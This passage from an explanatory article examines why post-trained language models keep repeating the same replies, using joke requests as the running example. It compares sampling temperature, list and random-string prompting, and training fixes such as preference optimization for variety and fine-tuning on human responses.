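| 1.0 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| 1.4 | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 77% | 60% | Almost none |

At a temperature of 1.4, the model still tells its most likely joke 93% of the time, but more than half of its jokes contain a mistake. Flattening the probabilities makes only nine other jokes more likely, but it also does this for 1,000 unsuitable tokens at every later step.

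Cutting off unlikely tokens prevents many of these mistakes, but it can also remove the other jokes. With top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, the software would keep only the favourite, because that joke accounts for more than 95% of the probability. Temperature works better for a less lopsided model, such as the earlier example with a 90% favourite.

A list avoids this problem because the model has already written the most likely joke when it starts the second, so it can write a different one at a normal temperature. In *String Seed of Thought*, another prompting method, the model first writes a random string and then derives its answer from it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes these strings as a source of randomness. The prompt stays the same, but the string before the answer can differ from one reply to the next.

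### Can a prompt undo training?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 study that training determines the loss of variety, which "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Verbalized Sampling seems to contradict this, since it changes only the prompt.

The two results conflict less than the claims do. Karouzos and colleagues tested one change at inference, switching off the model's reasoning before it answered, and this did little for open-ended writing. They didn't report a test with lists or probabilities, so their evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. However, they also cite Verine and colleagues (2025), who found that temperature can't restore variety lost in training.

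However, Verbalized Sampling doesn't change the model's reply to "tell me a joke", so a user who doesn't know about the method will still get the atoms joke. In that sense the loss remains in the weights, and a different prompt only avoids it. Even with the method, Tulu 3's poems were much less varied than the base model's. Running list prompts on each Olmo 3 checkpoint would show how much variety these prompts can recover at each stage of training.

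*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes "default collapse", in which a model keeps to one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, from "in-context steerability", the model's ability to take another perspective when told to. A model can lose variety by default and still be fully steerable. A chat model that always opens with the atoms joke but readily gives four others on request comes close to this.

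Their experiments suggest that further training can damage steerability too. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side, mostly through SFT, but also tested DPO and RLHF. Each model had 12 SFT runs, one for each side of six pairs of opposing values.

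Early in the first pass through the data, the SFT models were already choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions. Their ability to choose the other side when told to declined more gradually. Weakening the KL penalty worsened this decline under both RLHF and DPO. The effects also appeared in topics that the researchers had left out of training.

When Dierking and colleagues told a trained model to follow a given value, it failed mostly because it could no longer recognize which of two answers matched that value. Less often, it identified the matching answer when asked but didn't choose it when told to follow the value. Training the model only on questions about which answer matched a value restored much of its steerability and left its default answers mostly the same.

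This suggests that asking for other jokes might also stop working if training pushes a model hard enough. But the experiments used deliberately one-sided training on multiple-choice questions, and Dierking and colleagues say the setup isn't meant to describe deployed models. Some of their models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from two options. The joke results suggest that commercial models have kept much of their ability to produce other jokes.

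### Training for variety

Developers have to change the model's training data or its training objective to get varied jokes from ordinary requests. The TOFU loss and Slocum and colleagues' separate weight for entropy both change the objective. Diverse preference optimization, which Lanchantin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is one of the methods that build variety into preference training.

The earlier formula shows how preference data could do this, and how it could overcorrect. If a developer chooses preference pairs so that the rarer of two equally good jokes tends to win, the typicality weight α becomes negative. With β = 0.1 and α = −0.05, the exponent γ = 1 + α/β is 0.5, and the probabilities of the four coffee jokes move from 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16. At α = −0.1, all four have a probability of 0.25. At α = −0.2, the joke that was rarest becomes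 the most likely, at 0.48, so a developer who simply rewards rarity could replace one repeated joke with another.

Dierking and colleagues let the developer directly set the target share of replies for each perspective. Their method, stance-distribution matching, uses an AI judge to identify the perspective of each reply and keeps the shares close to the target while training raises the reward. In theory, this changes how often each perspective appears but still chooses among replies within a perspective as ordinary RLHF would. For jokes, a developer could set the share of each coffee joke at 25% and let the reward model influence the wording. The judge would have to recognise the same joke in different words, and somebody would have to decide on the shares.

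A third approach is to fine-tune on a sample of what people say. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, measures repetition by the collision probability, which is the chance that two replies to the same prompt match. It divides the model's collision probability by the target group's. A ratio of 1 means the model repeats itself as much as the target group does, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices as the group. For longer replies, the paper uses average similarity instead of exact matches.

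Collision probability is the chance that two jokes match. The gap between the model's collision probability and the target's is provably at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1, so if two jokes from the target group match 10% of the time, two from the model match at most 20% of the time. At a divergence of 1 or more, the bound gives no information, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

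The paper also explains why a small training set can make a model either less varied or more varied than the people it learns from. Suppose people tell ten jokes equally often, and a model learns exactly the shares in its training sample. With ten examples, some jokes will appear twice or more and others not at all, so the model's expected collision probability is 19% instead of 10%. With 100 examples, it is 10.9%. But if the model started with a much wider range of jokes and training has only partly changed it, it can still be more varied than people are.

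The researchers tested this on four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models were too repetitive before fine-tuning, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. Fine-tuning on enough real responses brought all four close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the typical ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below.

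Different training data could explain the apparent conflict with Olmo 3 Think's large loss of variety after SFT. That model learned from two other models, while the September study used answers from many people. A model that accurately learns data with little variety should become less varied.

A developer could collect one answer to "tell me a joke" from each of several thousand people and fine-tune a model on all the answers. If 10% of the people tell the scarecrow joke, a well-trained model will tell it 10% of the time. The model will also learn their bad jokes, so the developer would probably want to remove those first. But raters who prefer familiar jokes could bring the bias back when they choose which jokes to remove.

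Varied output from existing models may also improve training data. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of 1,000 mathematics questions with different prompts and fine-tuned three small models on each set. Average accuracy was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with the repetitive questions from direct prompting, but rose to 34.3% with those from plain lists and 36.1% with those from Verbalized Sampling. Nobody has shown that the same approach makes a model's jokes more varied.

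Two recent methods train models so that software can select different kinds of answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses mode tokens, which are markers that steer the model towards different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) gives developers a controllable way to sample several correct kinds of answer, and reports that this preserves variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. For a joke request, software could choose the kind of answer at random each time, so that refreshing the reply would redraw the kind of joke as well as the individual tokens.
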